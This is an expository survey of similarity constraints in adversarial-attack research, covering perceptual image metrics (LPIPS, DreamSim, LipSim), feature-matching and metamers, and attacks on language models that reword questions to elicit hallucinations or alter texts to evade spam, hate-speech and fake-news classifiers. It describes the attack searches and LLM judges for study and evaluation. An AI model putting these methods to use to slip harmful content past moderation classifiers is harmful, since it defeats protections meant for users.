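A flipped ranking doesn't mean the image would have crossed a threshold. Barely changing the pixels can't increase pixel distance much, yet rankings by pixel distance flipped in 24% of cases, presumably because the two versions started out almost equally far from the reference. With LPIPS on AlexNet, the two distances differed by 0.169 on average, so many of the flips required a substantial increase in distance. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were hard to see but did not ask people to judge the altered images.

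In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) ran a test closer to the constraint. They took 500 random ImageNet images and searched for the change that moved DreamSim's embedding furthest within an ℓ2 limit of 1.0. The average DreamSim distance between the original and altered images was about 0.6, a cosine similarity of about 0.4. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the images are 224 pixels square, the limit allows a typical change per pixel of only 0.7 brightness levels on a 0–255 scale. A cosine threshold of 0.9 would reject the average altered image, although nobody could see the difference.

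Both experiments attacked the metric directly. An ordinary robustness test attacks the target model, so it will disturb the encoder only by accident. Ghildyal and Liu's transfer experiment suggests roughly how often that might happen. They shifted pixels slightly to fool LPIPS with AlexNet, selected 2,726 successful images whose changes were hardest to see, and tested them on other metrics. The images flipped 2% to 31% of the rankings that each metric had got right. For LPIPS with VGG, the figure was 6%, rising to 43% when they added 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

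False rejections, in which the constraint rejects an image that has kept its meaning, may be common when the encoder and the target model respond to similar features. An attack that can compute the encoder's gradient can avoid some of these rejections by avoiding changes to which the encoder is sensitive.

### Different pictures with matching features

The opposite fault became visible when researchers tried to copy one image's features into another. Sara Sabour and colleagues devised such a method, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. It starts from a source image x and a guide image g of a different class, picks a layer f of the network, and solves

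minimise ‖f(x′) − f(g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε.

The resulting image still looks like the source image, but its features are close to those of the guide image. When Sabour's group converted those features back into a picture, the picture resembled the guide image.

If the source shows a cat and the guide shows a truck, x′ looks the same as the cat photo but has very different features, so the constraint would wrongly reject it as an altered version of that photo. The constraint would also wrongly accept x′ as an altered version of the truck photo, because the two have similar features despite looking completely different. If the attack had started from the truck and the target labelled x′ "cat", the attack would count as a success even though the target was right. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) make the same point about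 classifiers, that one altered image can show a classifier to be too sensitive or not sensitive enough, depending on the original it is compared with.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 classifiers, using the features just before the final layer. They picked two images at random and altered the first until its features matched the second's. When the classifier had been trained in the ordinary way, the altered image usually still looked like the original.

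Sabour's and Engstrom's groups both measured Euclidean distance, but a close match in distance also guarantees a high cosine. If the distance between two feature vectors is r times the length of one of them, with r below 1, the angle between them is at most arcsin r, so

cos ≥ √(1 − r²).

Two feature vectors don't have to match very closely to satisfy common cosine thresholds. If they differ by at most 20% of one vector's length, their cosine similarity is at least 0.98, and if they differ by at most 43%, it is at least 0.9.

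These image pairs prove that images with different meanings can pass the similarity test, but an attack still has to reach such an image. An attack that starts from the truck photo would have to change most of the pixels to produce the cat, and a pixel limit alongside the similarity constraint rules this out. Attacks that regenerate the whole picture with a diffusion model have no such limit, so an over-invariant encoder is a greater risk with those attacks.

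### Exact matches and model metamers

Jacobsen and colleagues found pairs of images whose class scores match exactly. They built an image classifier that can run backwards, because every output corresponds to exactly one input. For ImageNet, the first 1,000 numbers in the output are the class scores, and only these determine the label.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" combined the class scores of one image with the outputs that the classifier ignores from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. The new image looked like the second image but had all 1,000 class scores of the first, so the cosine similarity between its scores and the first image's is exactly 1 and passes any threshold. The classifier's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to the 30.4% of an ordinary ResNet-18, so the result isn't due to an unusually poor model. A gradient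 search on a standard ResNet-152 produced the same kind of failure, though the scores matched only approximately.

The example is strong evidence against using class scores as an embedding, but weaker evidence against using earlier layers, which may hold more detail. In the reversible network, the full output contains everything in the image, and only the part used for classification leaves out the visible content.

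Jacobsen and colleagues trace this to the usual training loss, which rewards a classifier for finding enough evidence for the right label but not for using all the evidence. To demonstrate this, they added to each handwritten digit in a training set a single pixel whose position revealed the digit. A ResNet learned the training data perfectly but mislabelled 73.8% of test digits without the pixel. If such a network served as the encoder, it might give two different digits similar embeddings because the added pixel was in the same place in both images.

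Jacobsen and colleagues' remedy trains a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trains the main network to prevent this. In the one-pixel test, this lowered the reversible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7%. The method needs a reversible network, and they did not test it in a similarity metric.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested how people see images with matching features. They changed random noise until its features at a chosen layer nearly matched those of a natural image, and called the result a model metamer. They accepted a metamer only if three measures showed a much closer match than between random pairs of natural images, and the network gave it the same label as the natural image.

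Participants then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks in the experiment, metamers from early layers were easy to recognise, but recognition fell at later layers and was near chance at the last ones. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels had the same problem, so switching from a classifier to a self-supervised encoder doesn't avoid it.

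A constraint that accepts an image that looks like noise makes an error, because such an image has no correct label to preserve. But these metamers were generated from noise and were not required to look like a natural picture, whereas an attack starts from a natural picture. They show what the features leave out, but not how often an attack would exploit it.

In the networks that Feather and colleagues tested, two images that match exactly at one layer also match at every later layer, but they can differ at earlier ones. Constraining early and late layers together, as LPIPS does, therefore allows fewer unrecognisable matches than constraining the final embedding alone. The drawback is that early layers also respond to harmless shifts.

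Feather and colleagues found that metamers that people couldn't recognise were often unrecognisable to other networks too. This suggests that much of what an encoder ignores is specific to that encoder.

### Why no threshold removes both errors

As with text, a harmless change to an image, such as different lighting, can lower cosine similarity more than a change of meaning does. When that happens, no threshold can accept the harmless change and reject the change of meaning.

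Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe this problem for any measure of distance. They say a distance is aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone with an aligned distance and one labelled example per class could classify any new image perfectly by finding the nearest example.

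A constraint that made no errors on any pair of images would also be a perfect classifier, and there would be little need to test another model. Judging only modest changes to a given image is easier.

Their experiments used pixel distance on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each digit, an algorithm searched for an image of a different digit within a limit on pixel change. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With a limit of 0.4 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the algorithm changed the label of 37% of the digits, and a person editing the digits by hand changed 88%.

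A classifier that resists all changes within this limit must then be wrong about many of the altered digits. A mathematical proof guaranteed that one network would keep the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change within the limit. On the hand-edited digits, its labels matched people's labels only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes within the limit preserve the digit.

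The percentages depend on pixel distance and simple digits, so they aren't error rates for deep features. Tramèr and colleagues note that their result implies nothing about a network's feature layers. It is still a reason for caution with encoders trained to keep their output steady when an image changes. If the changes used in training are large enough to alter the correct label, the encoder learns to ignore meaning. On larger images, a smaller change than one might expect can alter the label. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern that changes each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels and can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain.

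### Training a metric against attacks

One remedy for over-sensitivity is adversarial training of the metric. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) first confirmed this over-sensitivity in LPIPS by searching for changes of at most 0.05 per pixel that moved the features as far as possible. Nearly all the altered ImageNet-100 images had an LPIPS distance above 0.5 from the originals.

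They then retrained the weights that LPIPS gives to each channel. At every step, an attack altered one of the two distorted patches to make the metric rank the pair wrongly, and training adjusted the weights to correct the ranking. The table compares the two metrics' scores for agreement with human choices, in per cent. The attack could change each pixel of one patch by up to 8 brightness levels.

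| Type of distortion | LPIPS | LPIPS attacked | R-LPIPS | R-LPIPS attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, such as blur | 74.6 | 64.2 | 70.9 | 66.3 |
| Produced by neural networks | 83.5 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 75.2 |
| Enlarging small images | 71.4 | 58.9 | 71.8 | 63.3 |
| Adding colour | 65.5 | 58.7 | 65.6 | 58.0 |

The gain under attack is modest, at most about 5 points, and added colour shows no gain. The paper's histograms look much more favourable. Even on images that an attack had optimised against R-LPIPS itself, the R-LPIPS distances stayed well below 0.5.

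That comparison is valid only if a distance of 0.5 means the same thing in both metrics. Retraining can shrink all the weights, which lowers every distance, even between images that really are different. Ghazanfari and colleagues took 0.5 from Laidlaw's group as the point where people notice a change. But Laidlaw's group applied its limit to the square root of unweighted LPIPS, so 0.5 doesn't apply directly to either metric.

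The scale matters even more in their last experiment, which used R-LPIPS as the constraint in Laidlaw's attacks. With a limit of 0.5 on either metric, a classifier with perceptual adversarial training was 9.8% accurate on small CIFAR-10 images under the Lagrangian attack constrained by LPIPS, and 0.2% accurate when the constraint was R-LPIPS. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that R-LPIPS leads to stronger attacks, but accuracy would also fall if a limit of 0.5 allowed larger changes under R-LPIPS than under LPIPS. They support their claim that the changes are invisible with example images rather than human judgements. A fair comparison would set each metric's limit so that people notice the changes equally often.

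### Limiting how fast the embedding can move

*LipSim* replaces the encoder with one that has a mathematical limit on its slope. A network is 1-Lipschitz if moving its input by some ℓ2 distance never moves its output further than that distance:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

Ghazanfari and colleagues built a network from layers that each obey this limit and trained it to match DreamSim's embeddings on ImageNet. They then normalized its output to length 1 and fine-tuned it on the human judgements collected for DreamSim.

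For embeddings of length 1, 1 − cos(u, v) equals half the squared distance between them. The slope limit therefore gives

1 − cos(f(x), f(x + δ)) ≤ ‖δ‖²/2.

With LipSim, a pixel change with an ℓ2 size of 0.2 can't lower the cosine below 0.98, and a change of size 1.0 can't lower it below 0.5. Under attacks of that size, DreamSim's average cosine was about 0.4, while LipSim's measured distances stayed close to 0, which means cosines close to 1. The guarantee requires the network's output to have a length of at least 1 before the last step. This held for every image in DreamSim's dataset, but a program that uses LipSim as a constraint should check it for each new image.

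The table shows how often each metric chose the same variant as people when an attack altered the reference image.

| ℓ2 limit of the attack | DreamSim | LipSim |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| 1.0 | 16.7% | 79.8% |
| 2.0 | 0.9% | 72.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.9% | 61.8% |

LipSim is much more stable, but it scores more than 10 points lower on unaltered images. The figures under attack come from a single attack, and a stronger one might do better, while the guaranteed scores are lower. With the setting that gave the highest guaranteed score at small changes, LipSim's choice was provably correct and stable for 66.4% of the sets at an ℓ2 limit of 0.14, and for 23.5% at 0.42.

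### A slope limit does not separate different images

The slope limit is an upper bound, so it prevents similar images from having distant embeddings but allows different images to have the same one. For example, an encoder that gives every image the same embedding is 1-Lipschitz, and no attack can change its output. But every pair of images then has a cosine similarity of 1, so the constraint accepts everything.

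The limit can even force an image whose meaning has changed to pass the test. For example, the decimal point in a scanned price might be a single grey pixel, darker than the paper by a quarter of the brightness range in each colour channel. Erasing that pixel changes the image by √(3 × 0.25²) ≈ 0.43, so LipSim's cosine can't fall below 0.906, and the new price must pass a threshold of 0.9.

Ruling out false passes would also require a lower bound, a minimum angle by which any change of meaning moves the embedding. No such bound can hold for every change of pixels when the embedding has fewer coordinates than the image has pixel values, because a continuous encoder must then give some different images the same embedding. The bound would have to apply only to changes of meaning, and a program that could identify those changes would make the constraint unnecessary.

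Training LipSim on human judgements moves the embeddings of some different images further apart. But those judgements seldom involve a changed label, and Ghazanfari and colleagues didn't search for different-looking images with matching LipSim embeddings.

There is some evidence that adversarial training also reduces over-invariance. When Engstrom and colleagues altered one image to match a second image's features in an adversarially trained classifier, the altered image came to resemble the second image instead of the first. Matching the features closely required changing the pixels far more than the attacks used in training had. This suggests that similar features in such a network usually indicate similar content.

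Feather and colleagues found that some changes to training or architecture made metamers easier for people to recognise, but metamers from late layers remained much harder to recognise than natural images in every network they tested. A network's resistance to adversarial attacks did not fully explain how well people recognised its metamers. An encoder can therefore pass a test for over-sensitivity and still ignore differences that people see.

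### Testing an encoder for both faults

Two searches on a few hundred images can show which fault matters more for a given encoder and threshold:

1. **Over-sensitivity:** keep each image within a pixel limit too small to see, and minimise its cosine with the original. Record how many images fall below τ.
2. **Over-invariance:** pair each image with one from a different class, and alter the second image to maximise its cosine with the first. Keep it within a pixel limit that preserves its own class, and record how many pairs reach τ.

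The first search, like the LPIPS attacks, has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the original. People should check a sample of the second search's results, because an altered image that has come to look like its partner is not a false pass.

These searches measure the worst case, so their results will usually look worse than the error rates of an ordinary attack. They are most useful for comparing encoders, with a separately calibrated threshold for each. CLIP is a good encoder to include because it is commonly used and was the most fragile part of DreamSim. In the ranking test with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, CLIP by itself kept 29.9% agreement with people, compared with 72.3% for OpenCLIP and 81.9% for DINO. An adversarially trained version of CLIP should do better in the first search, but only the second tests whether it also separates images that people would label differently.

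## Checking that accepted examples keep their meaning

No threshold removes every false pass, so recent attacks on language models add a slower, stricter test to decide which results to accept. They still use cosine similarity to discard unlikely candidates during the search.

### A cheap filter and a strict test

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) uses this two-stage design to test question answering. A model receives a text and a question about it, and the attack rewords only the question. The attack succeeds if the model answered the original question faithfully but gives an unfaithful answer to the reworded one.

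The strict test is mutual entailment, which requires each question to follow from the other:

Eq(q, q′) = Entail(q ⇒ q′) and Entail(q′ ⇒ q).

Two sentences have the same meaning only if each entails the other. "The bank closed on Friday" entails "The bank closed", but the second doesn't entail the first because it leaves out the day. A test that checked only whether the first entails the second would accept them as equivalent.

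Questions aren't true or false, so entailment applies to them only loosely. The judge is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose instructions add more concrete conditions. The new question must have the same correct answer as the original, use equivalent technical terms, omit nothing important and add nothing irrelevant.

The word-replacement search in this study can try 64 candidates in each of 100 steps, or 6,400 per question, so calling the judge for every candidate would take too long. Instead, the search filters candidates by the cosine similarity between each candidate's Sentence-BERT embedding and the original question's, and the judge checks only the final result.

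The two stages make different kinds of errors. If the cosine filter rejects a harmless rewording, it never reaches the judge. If the filter accepts a change of meaning, the judge can still reject it, but the attack on that question then counts as a failure even though a valid rewording may exist. Resuming the search after the judge rejects an example would avoid this and require only a few more calls to the judge.

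### How many results survived

Sharma and colleagues tested five open models (Gemma 3 1B, Qwen3 4B, and Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and five that they reached through online services (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and MiniMax M2.1). The questions came from three datasets:

- FaithEval, whose texts deliberately contradict common knowledge
- ANAH-v2, which covers events, places and public figures
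- FailSafeQA, which uses long financial documents

They varied the cosine threshold only in the word-replacement search on FaithEval with the two smallest models. In the table, "raw" is the attack success rate before the entailment test, and "valid" is the rate after it. "Failed" is the share of raw successes that the test rejected. All figures are percentages.

| Cosine threshold | Gemma raw | Gemma valid | Gemma failed | Llama raw | Llama valid | Llama failed |
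|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100 | 6.7 | 93.3 | 100 | 15.4 | 84.6 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 14.3 | 85.7 | 100 | 8.3 | 91.7 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 7.1 | 92.9 | 100 | 7.7 | 92.3 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 100 | 7.7 | 92.3 |
| 0.95 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 0.0 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 80.0 |

With similarity thresholds up to 0.90, every search succeeded, but the entailment test rejected at least 84% of the results. Even at 0.99, it rejected at least three quarters of the raw successes. The paper reports lower rejection rates at 0.99, 60% and 66.7%, because it subtracts the valid success rate from the raw success rate without dividing by the raw rate.

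Sharma and colleagues chose 0.99 for their main experiments because it gave the most valid successes. The evidence for this choice is weak, since the percentages are consistent with samples of only 12 to 15 questions per row. Gemma's 20% would then be 3 of 15 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 48%, and its 14.3% at a threshold of 0.80 would be 2 of 14. The same attack on the same Llama model had a valid success rate of 27.3% in the main experiment but 16.7% in the table, a larger gap than most of those between thresholds. The table does clearly show that a high cosine cannot replace the second test.

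One likely reason for the many failures is that the search rewards any change that makes the model more likely to reply "Unable to answer". An easy way to get this reply is to turn the question into one that the text doesn't answer, which makes the reply correct.

The judge may also accept some of these changes. In one published example, the attack changed "total number of shares" to "total number per share" in a question about a company's stock. The model gave the right number for the original question but replied that it couldn't answer the changed one. The changed question makes little sense, so that reply is hard to call a mistake.

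In the main experiments, the word-replacement searches had valid success rates of 0% to 27% on the open models. Two searches in which a language model rewrites the whole question had rates of 4% to 61% on these models and 10% to 70% on the other models. Rewriting the whole question can produce a fluent paraphrase, which is hard to do by replacing one word at a time in a short question. The study covers smaller models that don't reason step by step before answering, so its rates may not apply to the strongest current models.

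### How far the judge agrees with people

Sharma and colleagues had two annotators apply the judge's criteria to a random sample of 150 examples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On equivalence, the judge agreed with each annotator (kappa 0.680 and 0.639) about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.634).

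The annotators considered 81.5% and 89.3% of the accepted pairs equivalent, so between a tenth and a fifth of the judge's approvals were still false passes. The published figures also imply that the judge accepted about 20% of the pairs that the first annotator considered different in meaning, and about 15% of the pairs that the second annotator considered different.

These error rates matter most when few candidates are valid. If a search returns 15 reworded questions that have all changed meaning, a judge that wrongly accepts 15% to 20% of them would pass two or three. No row of the threshold table seems to contain more than three valid successes, so the judge's mistakes could account for all of them. At most of the thresholds, fewer than two questions passed, which suggests that this search's results are easier to reject than the average pair in the human check. People would have to read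 the questions that passed to determine whether they kept their meaning.

### Judging equivalence during the search

*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) drops the cosine filter and uses a language model to judge equivalence during the search. The paper points out that similar questions can have different answers. Changing one character, from "24 = 2p" to "24 = 3p", changes the value of p. The rewording "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" has the same answer as the original question, though it shares far fewer words with it.

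SECA attacks models that answer multiple-choice questions. Each round has four steps:

1. A small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, writes three rewordings of each of the three current candidates.
2. The program keeps the rewordings that make a chosen wrong answer more likely than the best candidate so far does.
3. A larger model, GPT-4.1 Mini, compares these with the original question and rejects any that aren't equivalent.
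4. The three strongest candidates go on to the next round, for up to 30 rounds.

The judge checks only rewordings that improve the attack, which keeps the number of checks down. It compares each one with the original question, which prevents the meaning from drifting gradually.

The judge's instructions require mutual entailment, no added or missing information, the same meaning and the same correct answer. Liang and colleagues also give the judge the answer options and the correct answer to make its task easier, but this may lead it to accept a question whose meaning has changed if the correct option is still the same. In one chain of rewordings, "the wild progenitor of maize" became a "historical plant" that is the ancestor of modern maize. The correct option probably stays the same, which is acceptable for a test of the model's answers, but without the word "wild" the two questions don't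 strictly entail each other.

Two annotators also checked this judge. It accepted every pair that either annotator considered equivalent, so all its errors were false passes. One annotator considered only 77.4% of the accepted pairs equivalent, and the other only 67.7%. This implies that the judge accepted 25% of the pairs the first annotator considered different and 32% of those the second did. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 52 pairs, so they are rough estimates.

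The search may make the problem worse, because it can produce up to 270 rewordings per question and keeps those that mislead the target. A rewording that changes the meaning but gets past the judge has a good chance of being kept. Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of 0.00 for SECA's final questions, but the same judge filtered the questions and measured this error, so the figure isn't independent evidence that the questions kept their meaning.

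SECA's results also show why a study should test unaltered inputs in the same way as altered ones. The target models' outputs are partly random, and an attack counts as successful if at least one of 30 tries produces a wrong answer with a false or unfaithful explanation. Many unaltered questions met this standard.

| Target model | Unchanged questions | SECA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
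| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

The rewording therefore added between 18 and 32 percentage points, and the rest of SECA's success rate could have come from repeated tries alone.

### Scoring similarity from 1 to 10

A judge can also give a score, which then needs its own threshold. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attack language models that detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. In their main attack, a single language model explains the target's prediction, plans a change, writes the new text and scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10.

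They required a score of at least 7 from GPT-4o and at least 6 from Llama 3 70B. Llama gave dissimilar texts a 1 or 2 and similar texts a 6 or more, and never used 3, 4 or 5. Any threshold from 3 to 6 therefore gives the same result with Llama, but may not with another model. The scores need calibrating for each judge, just as τ does for each encoder, even though they look like a continuous scale.

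A language model can detect reversals of meaning that an encoder misses. Sultana and colleagues compared a sentence about a project that was "a complete success" with one about a project that was "a complete failure". The USE cosine was 0.82, enough to pass a threshold of 0.8, but GPT-4o gave the pair a score of 1.

They don't report how often the judge agrees with people, but they did inspect some of its results by hand. Llama gave high scores to spam messages that had lost most of their content. In the fake news test, the attack sometimes introduced a fictional scenario and still received a high score. Altered toxic and hateful messages were often less aggressive than the originals.

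This last error affects the correct label. In one example, the attack replaced an insult for a woman with "this person", after the planning step had specified a version without hateful or offensive language. A classifier that no longer labels the message hateful may well be right. The reported success rates on hate speech, 96.8% with GPT-4o and 98.9% with Llama, probably include many such cases. In a fake news example, the attack changed the claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a loan guarantee to say that he "supported" it, which could be true even if the original was false.

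A large disagreement between the judge score and the cosine is a sign that people should read the examples. For the hate speech texts that Llama produced, the average USE cosine was 0.10 and the average judge score was 7.7. A cosine average this low is unusual for texts that are supposed to mean the same thing, though it doesn't show that the meaning changed, because a good paraphrase can also have a low cosine.

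If the same model writes, judges and classifies the texts, it may fail to detect the same change in meaning in all three roles. Using a judge from a different model family reduces this risk, though two models trained on similar data may still share some errors.

### Reading a reported success rate

A reported attack success rate is hard to interpret without five facts:

1. **Encoder or judge:** which model, and which version of it, compared the two texts. For a judge, the instructions matter as well.
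2. **Scale:** whether the score is a cosine, an angular similarity, a distance, a rating or a yes-or-no answer.
3. **Threshold:** the value that the code applied, which may differ from the value in the paper.
4. **Reference text:** whether the program compared each candidate with the original or with the previous version, and whether it used the whole text or a window.
5. **Surviving share:** how many of the accepted examples passed a check that played no part in the search, preferably by people.

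The table applies this list to the attacks in this section. The first column covers the word-replacement search at the threshold used in the main experiments.

| | Word replacement | SECA | Scores from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder or judge | Sentence-BERT | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4o |
| Scale | Cosine | Yes or no | Rating |
| Threshold | 0.99 | Yes | 7 |
| Reference text | Original question | Original question | Original text |
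| Surviving share | 20% to 25% of raw successes, according to a model | 68% to 77% of accepted pairs, according to people | Not reported |

The entries in the last row aren't directly comparable because a model made the decisions for one and people made them for the other. SECA's human check also may not have used successful attacks, which are the examples most likely to be false passes.

If the fifth fact is missing, a reader can often estimate it by labelling a random sample of the successes, which takes a few hours. Many papers publish their altered texts or the code that produces them. Examples printed in a paper are less useful for this estimate because the researchers chose them.

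### From raw to valid success

To illustrate how to correct a success rate, suppose the target model correctly classifies 400 of the 500 texts in a test set. Only these 400 count towards the success rate. For 240 of them, the attack finds a change that passes the cosine threshold and alters the model's output, so the raw success rate is 240/400, or 60%.

A judge then accepts 96 of the 240 changes, which lowers the rate to 24%. To measure the judge's errors, people read 50 accepted changes and 50 rejected ones, chosen at random. They find that 40 of the accepted changes and 5 of the rejected ones kept the meaning.

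| Judge's decision | Changes | Share that kept meaning | Estimated valid changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 96 | 80% | 77 |
| Rejected | 144 | 10% | 14 |
| Total | 240 | | 91 |

About 77 of the 400 texts, or 19%, have a valid adversarial example that the judge accepted. Including valid changes that the judge wrongly rejected raises the total to 91, or 23%. Finding these required reading the rejected changes as well as the accepted ones. The first figure is more useful for someone who wants to use the accepted examples, for instance as training data, while the second is a better estimate of how often the attack found a real error.

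With a sample of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% runs from about 66% to 90%, so the 19% could be between 16% and 22%. Even 22% is far below the raw figure of 60%, so the raw figure greatly overstates the target's weakness.

The same method gives a rough correction for SECA. If 68% to 77% of its successful rewordings of questions for Llama 3.2 3B kept their meaning, the valid success rate would be between 54% and 62% instead of 80%. Unchanged questions had a success rate of 48%, so most of the apparent effect of rewording would disappear. The correction assumes that the share of false passes is the same among successful attacks as in the human check, but it may be higher.

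### Comparing attacks under the same constraint

An attack's higher success rate can come from a better search or a looser constraint. TextFooler had appeared stronger than the genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered texts and combines the most successful ones, but TextFooler limited word replacements less strictly. Morris and colleagues give the similarity thresholds as 0.5 for TextFooler and 0.75 for the genetic attack.

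The genetic search did slightly better than the other search when both used TextFooler's constraints, and again when both used the stricter constraints of TFAdjusted. The table shows the success rates on 1,000 short film reviews, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Search method | TextFooler's constraints | Stricter constraints |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 91.1% (77) | 10.6% (27) |
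| Genetic | 95.0% (3,226) | 12.0% (4,432) |

TextFooler reaches 91.1% under its own constraints, and the genetic search reaches 12.0% under the stricter ones. Nearly all of that gap comes from the constraints, so it doesn't show that TextFooler is far better.

With 1,000 reviews, a gap of 1.4 points between the searches could easily arise by chance. The gap of 3.9 points is less likely to be chance, but Morris and colleagues give a different success rate for TextFooler on this dataset, 86.6%, elsewhere in the paper and don't explain the discrepancy. The results are good evidence that TextFooler's search isn't better, and weaker evidence that the genetic search is.

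Under the stricter constraints, the genetic search gained 1.4 points over TextFooler but used about 164 times as many queries, so TextFooler may be more useful against a paid service. A fair comparison therefore requires giving both attacks the same query limit or plotting their success against the number of queries.

Even under the same constraints, a more thorough search may produce more invalid examples, because it has more chances to find changes that the constraints wrongly accept. This doesn't seem to have happened under the stricter constraints. People rated the two searches' examples 4.06 and 4.11 out of 5 on average for preserving meaning, and both searches changed about 11% of the words. Morris and colleagues report no such ratings for the comparison under TextFooler's looser constraints, so some of the genetic search's extra successes there may not preserve meaning.

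Checking a sample of examples from each attack can change which attack ranks first. It can also change how two encoders rank. In a test on hateful tweets by Herel and colleagues, USE gave more raw successes than SPE but far fewer valid ones.
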